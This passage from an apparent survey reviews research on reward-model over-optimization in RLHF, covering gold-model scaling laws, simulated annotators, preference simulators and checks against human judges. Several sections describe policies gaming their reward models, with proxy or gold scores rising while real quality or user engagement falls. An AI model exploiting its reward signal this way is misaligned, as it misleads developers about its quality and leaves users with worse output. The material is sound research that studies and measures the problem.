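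They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the result had moved from the initial policy by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. For best-of-$n$ sampling this divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 responses. The gold score, starting from zero, followed these curves:

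$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$ sampling. The gold score is 0.8 at $d = 1$ and peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 responses. With more responses, the proxy score keeps rising and the gold score falls.

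Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size did little better than guessing.

The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from people. Gao and colleagues call this its main limitation. They also warn that reward models tend to be similar to one another, so the results may not transfer to real settings. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate long answers, the gold score will keep rising while the answers get worse, and people may see the decline before the gold score falls.

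Later researchers used the same setup to look for remedies and test other methods. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reduced over-optimization by combining several proxies. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and found a similar rise and fall. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier work on over-optimization relies on synthetic settings, and its own "realistic" check uses the language model GPT-4o in place of people.

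#### How much the labels are worth

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their simplified model, the gold scores of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gain over the initial policy is then at most

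$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed divergence from the initial policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. A policy that moves further than the labels can support gains nothing from the extra distance.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs. The peak gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% when the number of labels $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so those data can't distinguish between the two formulas, but they do rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. When the researchers sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry model instead, a third of the labels changed, but the same formula still fitted well. They leave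 a test with human preferences to future work.

### Imitating annotators with prompts

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used existing language models as annotators instead of training a gold model. They created 13 simulated annotators by varying the model, the instructions and the examples in the prompt. For training, they also flipped 25% of the annotators' answers. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 for human labels.

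Without the flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. Flipping a quarter of the answers should lower their agreement to about 58%. Dubois and colleagues accepted the lower agreement because they wanted to reproduce how people vary as well as what they prefer on average. A person's answer differed from the majority of three human answers 35% of the time. The same measure of variation was 43% for the simulated annotators with flips and only 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt.

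Adding variation to the simulated labels changed the conclusions. With human labels or the noisy simulated ones, the policy improved and then got worse as it was optimized harder, but with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt it never got worse. The single-prompt labels also made picking the best of 1,024 responses look much better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, whereas PPO did better in the experiments with people. Noise can't be the only cause of over-optimization, though, because Gao and colleagues observed it with labels that contained no random errors.

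#### Does the ranking of methods hold?

Dubois and colleagues then trained and evaluated the same methods twice, once with simulated labels and once with human labels. The table shows how often the judges preferred each model's answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 responses | 45.0% | 50.7% |
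| Expert iteration (imitates its own best responses) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitation of 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitation of 10,000 example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (imitates the preferred responses) | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The reported rank correlation between the two pipelines is 0.98, but this figure includes ready-made models such as GPT-4, which differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank most of them correctly. For the six methods in the table, the correlation is 0.94, because the pipelines rank one neighboring pair in opposite order.

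Both methods in that pair imitate example answers and use no preference labels, so only the other four test whether simulated preferences can replace human ones. Those four ranked in the same order with simulated and human preferences, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This evidence is encouraging but limited, and it comes from a selected group of people. Dubois and colleagues kept only the 16 of 34 annotators who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time.

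### Simulators larger than the learner

Researchers now often use gold models to find out which questions are worth asking people. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built a preference simulator on Google's Gemini Pro and trained it on human comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. The simulator scores each response and samples its choice from the Bradley–Terry model. The learner used Gemini Nano, a far smaller model.

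The simulator gave the higher score to the response the human chose in 75.5% of unseen helpfulness comparisons and 74.8% of unseen harmlessness comparisons. These figures alone make it hard to judge how good the simulator is. If 75% of people prefer the same response in each pair, even a simulator that always picks the majority's choice will match a single person's answer only 75% of the time. But if everyone agrees on every pair, a simulator with the same score is wrong about a quarter of them. Researchers would need answers from many people on the same pairs to distinguish the two cases.

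Dwaracherla and colleagues intended to simulate people who disagree with one another. Their simulator gives the same answer 62% of the time on average when asked the same question twice, about the rate that a 75-to-25 split of opinion would produce.

The best method keeps several estimates of the reward. It draws two at random, takes the response that scores highest under each, and asks which response is better. It needed about 3,000 labels to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000.

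#### Efficient Exploration at Scale

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, extended this work to a simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The policies were Gemma models with 9 billion parameters. The researchers compared four ways of using the labels:

- *Offline:* the initial policy writes all the responses, and the reward model and the policy are each trained once.
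- *Periodic:* after every 25,600 labels, the researchers train both again and collect new responses from the latest policy.
- *Online:* the reward model and the policy change a little after every 64 labels.
- *Information-directed exploration:* this adds 100 small networks to the online method. The policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the simulator compares the two on which the networks' predictions vary most.

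Earlier online methods tended to collapse partway through training. In the basic version, a response's training signal is its predicted chance of winning minus one half. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every signal.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the offline method with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that the gain will grow from about 10-fold to 1,000-fold, so that a million labels with exploration would match a billion offline. This extrapolation is bold because it extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the 200,000 they had, one for each training prompt. The fitted curve is $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$, where $w$ is the average probability that the simulator prefers the trained policy's response to the initial policy's, $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are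 fitted. Using this curve assumes that enough labels would make the simulator almost certain to prefer the trained policy on every prompt.

Asghari and colleagues made the simulator much larger than the policies because people's choices may also be too complex for a language model to capture fully. They expect results from such a simulator to be more likely to hold for people. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes gold models similarly, with a small model imitating a powerful one to represent a large model imitating people.

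The size difference prevents the learner from copying the simulator exactly, which would make the task unrealistically easy. But the simulator still doesn't reproduce human fatigue, carelessness or inconsistency. The simulator and the learner also use the same Bradley–Terry formula, as in many robotics experiments. The same simulator labels the training pairs and scores the final policies, so a method that learned its quirks faster would look more efficient. Asghari and colleagues report no results with human raters.

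Other researchers also judge methods by how few oracle queries they need. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Haytham M. (2026) use the reward model's own labels wherever its estimates already seem reliable, and report competitive results with fewer oracle queries.

### Checking simulators against people

The simplest way to check simulated preferences is to compare them with human labels. *PanicToCalm* (2025), which describes a counseling chatbot for panic attacks, used GPT-4o to simulate preferences and asked three experts to judge 50 of the same pairs. The majority of the experts agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of them. With so few pairs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%.

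As with simulated robots, a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a good policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that the more accurate reward model sometimes produced the worse policy. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on stories posted to Reddit. On new pairs of human-written stories, its choices matched the votes 79% of the time.

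Raychev and colleagues then trained smaller models to imitate the gold model's judgments and used them to train story-writing policies. Models that reasoned before judging matched the gold labels more often than models that answered immediately, but policies trained with the latter reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight comparisons.

It is unclear whether readers would agree, because Raychev and colleagues did not ask people to compare the stories. In one of those runs, 94% of the stories from the policy at its peak began with the same line. A judge that sees two stories at a time is unlikely to notice this repetition. When Raychev and colleagues used a different language model to compare stories from two of the eight settings, it preferred the policies with the higher gold scores in only 42 of 80 cases.

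A second judge can still expose some failures. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) treats a policy as having exploited the gold model if its gold score rises while its GPT-4 score falls. This check misses any bias the two judges share. One could be a preference for long answers, which Dubois and colleagues found in both their simulated and human annotators.

Researchers can also ask the public to judge trained models. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), researchers trained language models with different reward models and put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one. They used the votes to find which tests of a reward model best predict people's opinions of the resulting language model. The same approach could show whether a labeling method that needs 90% fewer simulated labels also needs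 fewer human labels.

The closest recent test of a simulated gain is in online shopping. *UserArena* (2026) took two ways of ranking products that a company had already compared on real customers and ran both on simulated customers. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real difference in click rates. Four others reproduced between 2% and 30%, and two general-purpose GPT-6 models overestimated the difference. The method that had done better with real customers came out ahead in every simulator, but a single comparison is weak evidence that this would happen reliably.

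### Simulating people or replacing them

Developers can also use a language model's judgments to train a product directly, in which case the trained policy itself has to be good. In an experiment, simulated labels are good enough if the conclusions about methods also hold when people provide the labels, even if the trained policy is poor.

In *AlpacaFarm*, noisy simulated annotators imitated the variation in human judgments better than a single GPT-4 prompt did, but they were less useful for training. Human judges preferred the starting model to Davinci003 44% of the time. Training with PPO on human labels raised this to 55%, and training on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels raised it to 50%, but training on the noisy annotators' labels left it at 43%. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on a model's feedback, adds no such noise.

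*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with a reward model fitted mainly to annotators' preferences. Before the launch, the reward model scored each new version higher than the previous one 54% to 58% of the time, but human raters preferred the new version only 50% to 53% of the time.

On conversations from users, the twelfth version had a reward-model win rate of 70.7% against its predecessor. But in a week-long test with randomly chosen users, engagement among those who used the characters fell by 2.9%. A win rate of only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers had already pointed to a problem. Nie and colleagues now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a sign of over-optimization. The next three versions stayed below that limit and increased engagement again.

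This resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with a gold model, although engagement isn't the same as quality and only one version failed in this way. Higher reward scores can also make no difference to users. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a production test of a recommendation system in which one training method improved some reward scores without significantly changing the main measures of engagement.
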